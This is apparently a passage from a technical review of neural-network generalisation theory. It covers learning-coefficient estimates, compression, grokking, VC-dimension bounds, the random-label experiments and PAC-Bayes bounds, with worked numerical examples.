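Other checks test the sampler itself. On a small ReLU network, Lau and colleagues got the same estimates from random batches as from a slower method that uses all the data and corrects its numerical errors. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites work by Hitchcock and Hoogland as evidence that local sampling recovers the geometry around a solution. None of these results calibrates the method on an ordinary image or language model, whose true λ is unknown. The linear networks were also easy cases, because inputs as large as 10 and weights of ordinary size make the loss steep in the directions that matter.

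### Estimates for image and language models

Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,863,690 weights on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The estimate λ̂ was around 1,000 and varied little over 80 training runs, whereas half the parameter count is about 932,000. If the true λ were 1,000, the law λ/n would give an excess loss of 0.017 nats for a Bayesian prediction, compared with 15.5 nats under the classical rule. The smaller figure is plausible for a good digit classifier, but the study did not compare it with the measured test loss.

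They also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on about 5 billion tokens of text. It had 3.4 million weights, and its λ̂ was again a small fraction of that number and stable over ten runs.

Urdshals and colleagues measured λ̂ in Pythia, a family of open language models that were all trained on the same text in the same order. λ̂ was in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, while d/2 for the largest is 3.45 billion. In most of the models, λ̂ rose smoothly during training.

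They consider these values unrealistic. With λ = 300, the penalty λ ln n for a hundred billion tokens is 7,600 nats, or about 1.4 kilobytes, which is hardly enough to specify a model of English, even allowing for the constant that the formula leaves out. The sampling settings partly explain the low estimates. Since λ̂ is 30 times the average rise in loss, a λ̂ of 100 means that the sampled networks were on average 3.3 nats per token worse than the trained one. These samples cover a wide region of mostly poor models, whereas the law concerns parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. The estimates may still be useful for comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings, which is how Urdshals and colleagues use them.

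### Comparison with compression

A network should be easier to compress if its weights can change slightly in many directions with little effect on the loss. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues used this to test λ̂ against compressibility, which can be measured without sampling. One of their compression methods was quantisation, which rounds each weight to the nearest of a small number of evenly spaced values.

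Their argument for a link compares volumes. Rounding places a network in a small cell of weight space, and the loss stays within a tolerance ε if the cell fits inside the region of good settings. The cell's volume is proportional to the spacing to the power d, and the region's volume is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives the number of bits needed per weight:

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Equal volume does not guarantee that the cell fits, so this is a heuristic. In each Pythia model, the smallest number of rounding values that kept a checkpoint's loss within 0.5 nats of the original rose linearly with λ̂ during training, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for) of 0.98 or more. The fitted lines leave out some checkpoints.

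Other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights gave less regular results.

| Method | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | Linear over much of training |
| Replacing weight matrices by low-rank products | Models with higher λ̂ mostly compressed less; the trend flattened late in training for the largest |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly fell as λ̂ rose |
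| Adding noise of equal size to all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks because both λ̂ and the number of rounding values increase with training time. Plotting the number of rounding values against the training step gives a similar curve, and anything else that grows steadily during training might correlate with it as well. A stricter test would compare networks with the same amount of training but different λ̂.

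The data also do not confirm the formula, which makes the logarithm of the number of rounding values linear in λ, whereas the study reports a linear relation for the number itself. For λ = 300, d = 6.9 billion and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, but even two rounding values require a whole bit. The experiment does show that λ̂ tracks a change in how sensitive these models are to rounding. Some guarantees on test error are also based on compressibility, but these fits do not measure test error.

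### Does λ̂ predict test error?

The most direct evidence in favour comes from ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights. Lau and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy, even where the training loss had fallen to zero in every run. A penalty on large weights also lowered λ̂.

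These comparisons rank networks of one design but do not predict their error in nats. They may also reflect curvature more than singularity. At the settings used, the sampler needed about 2,200 steps to explore a direction with curvature 1 and about 22,000 for curvature 0.1, but the chains had at most 3,000 steps. A training method that finds solutions with lower curvature would therefore lower λ̂ even if the true λ stayed the same.

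Modular arithmetic shows the difference between fitting and generalising more clearly. The task is to add two whole numbers below a prime p and give the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 53 there are 2,809 possible questions. Networks trained on some of these questions often answer all the training questions correctly long before they can answer the others. Their accuracy on the others then rises suddenly, a pattern known as grokking.

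Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, followed a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units through 100 training runs. λ̂, computed from the training data alone, rose to a peak while the network was memorising, then fell as accuracy on unseen questions climbed. The sum of the loss curvatures followed a similar path until the network had generalised, then rose again while λ̂ kept falling to a plateau, so λ̂ was not just a measure of that sum.

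In the same study, however, the final λ̂ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to generalise. A wide network can therefore have a much higher λ̂ than a narrow one even when both answer every question correctly.

The study's formulas do not fit easily with its explanation that networks move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. For K hidden units, the formula for the generalising solution is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 80,900 for this network, while the formula for the memorising solution gives a lower value, between 2,800 and 27,100. The comparison is not quite fair, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out its weights. The order would also reverse if the generalising network effectively used only a few units, as Cullen and colleagues allow. Its λ would fall below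 the upper memorisation value if it used fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units, and below the lower value if it used no more than 35. But the measured growth of λ with width suggests that wider networks do use more units.

Lakkapragada trained 500 similar networks, of which 168 grokked, to test a hypothesis borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction rates that a transition takes longer the more it lowers the free energy. Lakkapragada judged the results consistent with this, but the relation was weak. In a different toy model, the direction of the trend depended on the method of detecting transitions.

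Both experiments concern when a network changes, and neither tests whether λ̂ predicts its final error. Lakkapragada offers some evidence on this from a smaller comparison, in which a wide ReLU network that memorised its data while fitting sine waves had a lower λ̂ than a simple model that generalised.

The theory allows for such a case. The expected loss of a posterior confined to one region has two parts, the best loss available in that region and a term λ/n for learning within it. A memorising network generalises poorly because the first part is large, and λ̂ measures at most the second. A low λ also does not mean that a function is simple in any general sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for the identity and 1/16 for the table.

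Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different local learning coefficients. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) calculate this coefficient, λ, for a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, whose target matrix has rank 1. At three settings that reproduce the target exactly, λ is 7, 10.5 and 7. All three have the same test error, so λ at a single setting cannot determine the error there. It describes learning in the surrounding region.

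### Two theorems without a posterior

Watanabe's laws apply to Bayesian learners, but neural networks are trained by gradient descent. In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi proved two inequalities that connect the learning coefficient λ to quantities defined for any training method.

One inequality concerns the matrix H of second derivatives of the expected loss at a local minimum. Its rank is the number of directions in which the loss is curved, and

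rank H ≤ 2λ.

The proof changes coordinates so that, near the minimum, the excess loss is a sum of r squares, where r is the rank of H, plus a non-negative remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the region of good settings, which can only lower λ. The r squares alone have λ = r/2, so the full loss has λ of at least r/2. For a² + b² at the origin, the rank and 2λ are both 2. For (ab)², the rank is 0 but 2λ is 1, because λ also depends on the fourth-order rise in the loss, which is not reflected in H. MacKay's effective number of parameters, computed from the same curvatures, is at most the rank, so it is also at most 2λ.

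The other inequality bounds a covering number. Take all settings within a distance δ of a setting w₀ that has the lowest possible expected loss. The covering number N(τ) is the smallest number of loss functions such that every setting's loss is within τ of one of them on essentially all possible data. For some constants L and C that depend on the model, and for every τ greater than Cδ²,

N(τ) ≤ (1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ).

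Moving in a direction without curvature changes the loss on any example by at most about δ², so only the r curved directions need covering. Since r is at most 2λ, a small λ means that the neighbourhood contains few distinguishable predictors.

Standard arguments turn a covering number into a limit on the generalisation gap. With high probability, the gap of every setting in the neighbourhood is at most

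96 √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + a small allowance for chance,

where B is the largest possible loss there and C is a larger constant than before. This holds for all the settings at once, so it doesn't matter whether gradient descent, Bayesian sampling or some other procedure chose one of them. That is the link to ordinary training.

The guarantee is numerically weak. With λ = 1,000, n = 60,000 and L = B = 1, the first term is 17.5, even though the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion examples. The proof also uses λ only as an upper limit on the rank. Replacing 2λ with the rank would give a bound at least as tight, so the theorem does not show that λ contains information about the gap that H does not.

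The bound on the gap assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the weights exactly matches the best possible predictor. This is doubtful for photographs and text. The rank inequality holds without this assumption.

The theorem also applies only if the trained weights lie within δ of w₀, and it does not establish whether training gets there. A network that has memorised noisy labels may be far from every such w₀. The term Cδ² stays the same however large n becomes, unless the neighbourhood shrinks. A tiny neighbourhood reduces the term but assumes that training has already come very close to an ideal solution, and how training does so is most of what a theory of generalisation has to explain.

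Both theorems require an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Muta and Imaizumi compared λ̂ with the curvatures of small networks whose true function was zero. In networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large curvatures. In ReLU networks the results did not clearly support the inequality.

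## Worst-case bounds and the random-label experiment

The estimates d/2n and λ/n describe the average error for one data source that meets certain conditions. Statistical learning theory, which shares the abbreviation SLT with singular learning theory, instead sets limits on the generalisation gap that hold for every data source. It grew out of a 1971 theorem by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The limits require independent examples, but not a true model, curvature or a very large sample. However, a limit that holds for every data source must also hold for the worst one, and photographs may be much easier to learn from.

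### A finite list of classifiers

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average of n independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

P(|training error − expected error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 50,000 examples, the chance of a gap larger than one percentage point is at most 1 in 11,000.

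Training breaks the condition, because it chooses the classifier after seeing the data and may choose one whose training error is low by luck. The solution is to make sure that no classifier on the list is misleading. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one strays by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, or 2M exp(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

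ε = √[(ln M + ln(2/δ))/(2n)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list has a gap of at most ε, so the bound holds whichever one training chooses. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.7 percentage points for a list of one classifier and 1.4 for a list of a million. The bound grows this slowly because it depends on M only through log M.

A neural network on a computer also has a finite number of possible settings, since the computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 2 to the power 53 million settings, and the bound on the gap between its training and test error is 1,900 percentage points. The bound is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 100 points. Lowering the bound to 10 points would take 1.8 billion training images.

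The limit is better for a classifier that makes no training errors. One with an expected error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The same union bound then gives

ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n,

or 0.04 percentage points for the list of a million. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs usually reveals itself within a few times 1/ε examples, whereas telling an error rate of 30% from one of 30% + ε takes about 1/ε². This doesn't help the Inception network, whose ln M is more than 700 times n.

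### Lines in the plane

If the weights can be any real numbers, M is infinite and the union bound fails. But many settings of the weights label a given set of inputs the same way, so we can count labellings instead.

A classifier that draws a straight line across a plane and labels everything on one side positive can produce all eight labellings of three points, provided the points do not lie on one line. It cannot produce every labelling of any four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

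The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines in the plane and k + 1 for linear classifiers with k input numbers, which equals their number of weights, counting the threshold. The VC dimension of other classes can be much larger than the number of weights.

Write V for the VC dimension (not to be confused with the prior volume V(ε) used earlier). By a theorem of Sauer, a class labels n inputs in at most (en/V)^V ways once n exceeds V. Lines produce only 9,902 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of 100 points in general position. The logarithm of this count can therefore take the place of ln M. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so it counts labellings of 2n inputs. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural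 Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, quote a version with explicit constants:

gap ≤ √[(8V ln(2en/V) + 8 ln(4/δ))/n].

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 8 percentage points for lines in the plane, but already 148 points for a linear classifier that uses all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

Solving for n gives the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best error rate in the class with a stated probability. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, this number is V/ε if the class contains a perfect classifier and V/ε² otherwise.

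### How many examples a network needs

In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) applied this theory to networks whose units output one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. Each unit is a linear classifier, so Sauer's theorem limits the number of ways it can label a given set of inputs. Multiplying these limits over all N units shows that a network with d weights has a VC dimension of at most 2d log₂(eN).

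They conclude that if a network has at least

(32d/ε) ln(32N/ε)

training examples and gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them right, it will almost certainly get at least a fraction 1 − ε of new ones right. Without the constants and the logarithm, this is d/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested that rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice. The theorem itself is far more demanding. For 10,000 weights and 100 units it requires 33 million examples, compared with 100,000 under the rule of thumb. They called the constant 32 an overestimate that they had made no serious attempt to reduce.

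Even the rule of thumb, d/ε, fails for the small Inception network. At the network's test error of 14.25%, d/ε is 11.6 million images, about 230 times as many as the network was trained on.

Modern networks mostly use ReLUs, which make the VC dimension larger. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, show that the largest VC dimension for a given size grows like

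weights × layers × log(weights),

except in networks with nearly as many layers as weights. With threshold units, depth makes no such difference. Their construction shows why depth matters for ReLUs. A single weight can store a long string of labels in its binary digits. The first layer selects the right weight, and later layers read off its digits a few at a time until they reach the label for the current input.

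For a network with 11 million weights and 18 layers, multiplying weights by layers gives about 200 million, roughly 4,000 times the number of CIFAR-10 training images. A particular network may have a lower VC dimension, because the result applies to the most flexible design of each size.

### Why no better universal guarantee exists

A cleverer proof could reduce the constants, but not the basic dependence on V. Suppose a class can label some set of V inputs in every possible way. Let the data source produce one of these inputs with probability 1 − 4ε and split the remaining 4ε equally among the others. Coin tosses fix the labels in advance. A sample of n examples contains about 4εn draws of the rare inputs, so a sample of fewer than about V/(8ε) examples misses at least half of them.

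The labels in the sample contain no information about the labels of points outside it, so any learner gets about half of those wrong. Its error rate is then about ε or more, even though the class contains a perfect classifier. For V = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this happens with any sample of fewer than about 1.25 million examples.

Baum and Haussler use a rigorous version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. For some data sources, any training method needs on the order of d/ε examples, which matches their upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. No substantially better guarantee can therefore hold for all data sources.

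The bad data source is artificial, however, and its labels follow no pattern. In real data, the photographs of cats in a training set help a network recognise other cats. A better guarantee has to use a fact like this about the data, or one about how training chooses among the classifiers.

Researchers have long known that networks can generalise better than worst-case bounds guarantee. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues mention experiments on handwritten characters in which networks generalised well from considerably fewer examples than they had weights. They also report a conjecture by Vapnik that training reaches only a limited part of the class, with a much smaller effective dimension. If so, the theory might still work with that smaller dimension in place of V.

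### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in a paper posted in 2016 and published in 2017. They replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings. If training could reach only a small set of well-behaved functions, it should have failed to fit the random labels.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used the small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet (an older image-recognition design), and fully connected networks with 512 units in each hidden layer. One Inception variant left out batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. The results without regularisation were as follows.

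| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

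They also trained a full-size Inception network on ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs, with labels assigned at random from its 1,000 classes. The network learned 95.20% of these labels, although they had not tuned its settings for this task. Its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Random labels made training slower, but not by much. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long.

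In other runs, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the images instead. They shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image's pixels differently, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set. They began to fit noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of dogs do.

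In further experiments, each label had a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily to 90% as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, they memorised the wrong labels but still learned something from the right ones.

Regularisation did not explain the difference between true and random labels. With true labels, it improved the results but was not essential. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.75% to 89.31% with randomly cropped training images, and to 86.03% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, accuracy on new images was 59.80% without regularisation, 72.95% with altered copies of the training images, and 77.84% with weight decay and dropout as well. (Dropout switches off random units during training.)

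Regularisation rarely stopped networks from memorising random labels. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of them with dropout and weight decay, and 87.81% with weight decay alone. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted every random label with weight decay, but AlexNet did not.

### What the experiment rules out

After training on random labels, Inception had a gap of 90 percentage points. Any valid bound on the gap that depends only on the class, the sample size and the chosen probability must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, whose gap was 14 points. No measure of the class alone, including the parameter count and the VC dimension, can distinguish the two cases.

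The argument also covers the training procedure, which was the same for true and random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, use the term *effective capacity* for the size of the set of functions that training can reach. This set may be much smaller than the whole class, as Vapnik conjectured, but it is still large enough to include functions that memorise the training data.

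Sorting the ten classes into two groups of five turns each random labelling into a random two-way labelling. If the network can fit at least half of all two-way labellings of the 50,000 images, Sauer's theorem implies that the grouped classifier has a VC dimension of at least 25,000. Even a VC dimension of 25,000 gives a limit of about 310 percentage points on the gap between training and test error.

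Two refinements of the classical theory fail for similar reasons. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best classifier in a class can match random labels on the actual training inputs. It depends on those inputs but not on their true labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is replaced, for any possible training set. A small value would guarantee a small gap between training and test loss even with random labels, where the gap is in fact large, so the training procedure cannot be uniformly stable over that many passes through the data.

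The experiment does not rule out measures that depend on the true labels or on the trained weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a classical method of this kind, structural risk minimisation. The analyst arranges the classifiers in advance into a series of increasingly complex classes, and each classifier gets a limit based on the simplest class that contains it. A network trained on true labels could then have a much lower limit than one trained on random labels, if somebody found the right series. Researchers later developed guarantees for trained networks with the same aim, but Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019 that many of these guarantees have a limitation of their own.

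Yu and colleagues base their guarantee on the data source instead. Suppose a two-layer network with W₀ hidden units and bounded weights can classify every possible input correctly by some margin. Then a two-layer network with the same limits on its weights that minimises the training loss will very probably reach a chosen error rate, provided that both the network and the sample are large enough. Its width must be at least a constant times W₀ divided by the product of the margin and the error rate, but the required sample size does not grow with its width. No network can classify every possible input correctly when the labels are random, so the theorem does not apply to random labels. The theorem therefore separates the two cases, but with 3,072 inputs, W₀ = 100, a margin of 1 and all unstated constants set to 1, its bound is vacuous below about 10¹² examples.

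The objection also does not apply to the learning coefficient λ, because λ depends on the true function. For random labels on CIFAR-10, the best predictor ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 10%. A network can do this by setting its last layer to zero. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would therefore come to ignore the images. Gradient descent instead memorised their labels, so Bayesian results do not describe the trained network in this case.

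Training on random labels resembles ordinary learning in some ways. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels for some CIFAR-10 images and then trained on different images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second, so the networks had learned something useful about the images. It could also hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that memorising networks learn simple patterns first. It also cites evidence that a probe, which is a separate classifier applied to a network's internal features, can generalise better than the network itself.

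Fitting random labels does not determine how a network classifies new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs. By contrast, any two networks that classify 85.75% of the test images correctly must agree on at least 71.5% of them.

### Average-case curves from statistical physics

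Since the 1980s, physicists had instead studied how the average error falls as the sample grows, for a known distribution of inputs and a known rule behind the labels. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treat the trained network as a random draw from a distribution that favours low training loss, where a temperature sets the amount of randomness. They let the number of weights and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio. The error eventually falls as a power of the sample size in smooth networks, but it drops suddenly to zero in some networks with discrete weights or threshold units.

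The simplest example is a linear classifier with d weights, each either +1 or −1, that learns from labels produced by another classifier of the same kind. Haussler and colleagues refine the union bound by sorting the classifiers by their actual error, whereas the standard version treats every error above ε as if it were exactly ε. Very few classifiers differ from the correct one in only a handful of weights. The many that differ in about half their weights have an error near 50%, so a few examples eliminate most of them.

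For inputs spread evenly in all directions, the expected number of wrong classifiers that fit all the data tends to zero once there are more than 1.448 examples per weight. At that point the upper bound on the error drops from about 26% to zero. A less rigorous calculation from physics places the actual drop at 1.245 examples per weight. With 10,000 weights, the refined bound guarantees a perfect classifier after about 14,500 examples, whereas the standard union bound requires about a million.

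According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the same classifier can fit random labels up to about 0.833 examples per weight. At 0.8 examples per weight, it can therefore memorise random labels, but it also does better than chance on new inputs when another classifier of the same kind supplies the labels. The theory accounts for both the memorisation and the generalisation.

Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, argue that such models already allowed for what Zhang and colleagues observed. They describe training with two quantities, load and temperature. Load is the number of correctly labelled examples divided by the network's capacity, and temperature falls as training continues. Randomising 10% of 50,000 labels reduces the effective sample to 45,000 and so lowers the load. If the load falls below a critical value, the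 network still fits its training data but generalises much worse. Stopping training early keeps the temperature higher and can restore good generalisation. They remark that the random-label result was not so easy to reproduce.

Martin and Mahoney's account shows that the experiment need not have surprised anyone who knew the older models. It explains real networks only qualitatively, because they don't calculate the capacity or critical load of any network that Zhang and colleagues trained. The CIFAR-10 results also don't show the sudden jump, since test error rose steadily as more labels became random. Martin and Mahoney allow for smooth behaviour at high temperatures, but they have no way to calculate the temperature in advance, so either a jump or a steady rise would fit their model.

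## Bounds that depend on the trained network

After the random-label experiment, theorists looked for a quantity that, unlike the parameter count, is small in a network trained on true labels and large in one that has memorised random labels. They tried the size of the weights, how far the weights moved during training, and the size of the smallest file that stores the network. They also tried the margin, which is how much higher a network scores the right class than the runner-up, and the amount of noise one can add to the weights before the training error rises. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes large, precisely set weights, so all of these quantities should differ between the two networks.

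These quantities appear in upper bounds on the generalisation gap, which are weaker statements than the classical d/2n. The classical formula gives a value for the average excess loss, so measurements can show that it is too high or too low. A bound of 20 percentage points is correct whether the gap is 19 points or 0.1. A network with a bound of 30 points may also have a smaller gap than one with a bound of 20.

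### Weight size and margin

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro published a typical bound in 2018, which Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, restate. Take a network with k layers of h units each, trained on n examples. With high probability, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, its expected error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus

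(B k √h)/(γ √n) × ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖ × √(Σ ‖W_i − Z_i‖²_F / ‖W_i‖²).

The analyst chooses the margin γ. A larger γ shrinks this second term but leaves more training examples short of the margin. B is the length of the longest input vector. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖ is the most that layer i's weight matrix can stretch a vector, so the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can amplify a small change. Z_i is the matrix of layer i's random initial weights, and ‖W_i − Z_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared changes that training made to them. The last factor measures how far the weights moved, relative to their size.

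The parameter count no longer appears in the bound, but the product of norms grows exponentially with depth. Five layers that each stretch vectors by up to a factor of 3 give a product of 243, and ten give 59,049. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, evaluated a closely related bound for digit classifiers with nine hidden layers. Its values were above 10¹⁵, while the networks' actual generalisation gap was about 0.02.

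### From file size to a guarantee

The union bound for a finite list gives every classifier an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, assign each classifier h a number P(h) so that the numbers add up to at most one, and give h the share P(h)δ. Setting Hoeffding's limit on the chance of a gap above ε, exp(−2nε²), equal to P(h)δ gives

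gap of h ≤ √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/(2n)],

for all classifiers at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces this bound to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. It is tight when a classifier with a high P(h) happens to fit the data. P does not have to describe anyone's beliefs, and training does not have to use it. As Wilson points out, a badly chosen P only makes the bound looser.

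One general choice of P(h) halves with every extra bit in the file that stores h. If the file has C bits, ln 1/P(h) is C ln 2, plus about 2 ln C to mark where the file ends. The program that reads the file adds nothing to this total if it was chosen before anyone saw the data.

Suppose a network trained on 60,000 digit images fits in a file of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 5,566 nats and the gap is at most 21.5 percentage points. With 50,000 images, limiting the gap to 10 points would require a file of about 180 bytes, but the small Inception network needs 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per weight.

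### The PAC-Bayes bound

A file specifies one exact network, even if many nearby settings of the weights would do equally well. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds avoid this unneeded precision by replacing the single network with a distribution Q over weights, such as the trained weights plus random noise. P is now a prior distribution over weights, fixed before seeing the data.

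Let g(w) be the gap of the setting w. For any fixed w and any t > 0, a lemma of Hoeffding limits the average of exp(t g(w)) over possible training sets to exp(t²/8n). The limit also holds after averaging over w drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P exp(t g) ≤ exp(t²/8n)/δ.

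The next step passes from P to Q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, which gives

ln E_P exp(t g) = ln E_Q [(P/Q) exp(t g)] ≥ t E_Q g − K(Q‖P),

where K(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P. Combining the two lines,

E_Q g ≤ [K(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ]/t + t/(8n),

and the best value of t turns this into

E_Q g ≤ √[(K(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ)/(2n)].

The best t depends on Q, which depends on the data, but this proof requires t to be fixed before the data are seen. A more careful proof removes this restriction and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2√n/δ), which is a few nats larger.

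A sharper version helps when the training error is low. Let q̂ and q be the average training error and expected error of networks drawn from Q. Then

K(q̂‖q) ≤ [K(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where the left side is the divergence between two coins with those probabilities. If q̂ is zero, the expected error is at most about K(Q‖P)/n.

Suppose, for example, that training on 60,000 digit images moves the weights a distance of 10 from their initial values. Let Q add independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every trained weight, and let P add the same noise to the initial weights. The divergence between the two distributions is the squared distance over twice the noise variance, or 100/0.02 = 5,000 nats. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 20.4 percentage points. If the noisy networks misclassify 3% of the training images, their expected error is at most 23.4% by the simple formula and 15.4%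 by the sharper one. If the weights tolerated noise with standard deviation 0.2, the divergence would fall to 1,250 nats and the bound on the gap to 10.2 points.

The number of weights does not appear in this calculation, although the same amount of noise in each weight usually disturbs a larger network more. The norm-and-margin bound comes from the same argument. The proof uses noise too weak to change any classification made with margin γ, and the spectral norms limit how much the layers amplify that noise.

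If Q is the prior restricted to settings that make no training errors, K(Q‖P) is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of that region. The guarantee then depends on the volume of that region, as the free energy does in singular learning theory.

### Limits for image classifiers

For more than a decade, PAC-Bayes bounds on neural networks were non-vacuous only for tiny networks, such as those with two hidden units in a 2001 calculation. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, chose Q to minimise the bound itself and obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights trained on tens of thousands of examples. Wilson reports that, on digit images, the bound was non-vacuous with true labels and vacuous with noisy ones, so, unlike the VC dimension, it distinguishes the two cases. However, the bound applies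 to a stochastic network, which adds random noise to its weights, and not to the network that ordinary training produced.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, combined PAC-Bayes with compression. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by confining the weights to a subspace with far fewer dimensions.

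| Data and year | Compressed size | Limit on error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2018 | 6.23 KB | 46% | 90% |
| Digits, 2022 | 0.38 KB | 11.55% | 90% |
| ImageNet, 2018 | 358 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, 2022 | 46.3 KB | 94.1% | 99.9% |

All four limits apply to the compressed network. For the 2018 results, that network was also retrained and stochastic, according to Nagarajan and Kolter's summary on the Locus Lab website.

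The sharper PAC-Bayes formula can be used to estimate the training error of the compressed networks. A file of 0.38 KB contains about 2,100 nats, or 0.035 per digit image, and an error limit of 11.55% then corresponds to a training error of about 4%. For ImageNet, 46.3 KB comes to 0.2 nats per image, and a limit of 94.1% corresponds to a training error of about 75%. The ImageNet guarantee is therefore valid, but it applies to a network too inaccurate to be useful. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues misclassified only 22% of new ImageNet images.

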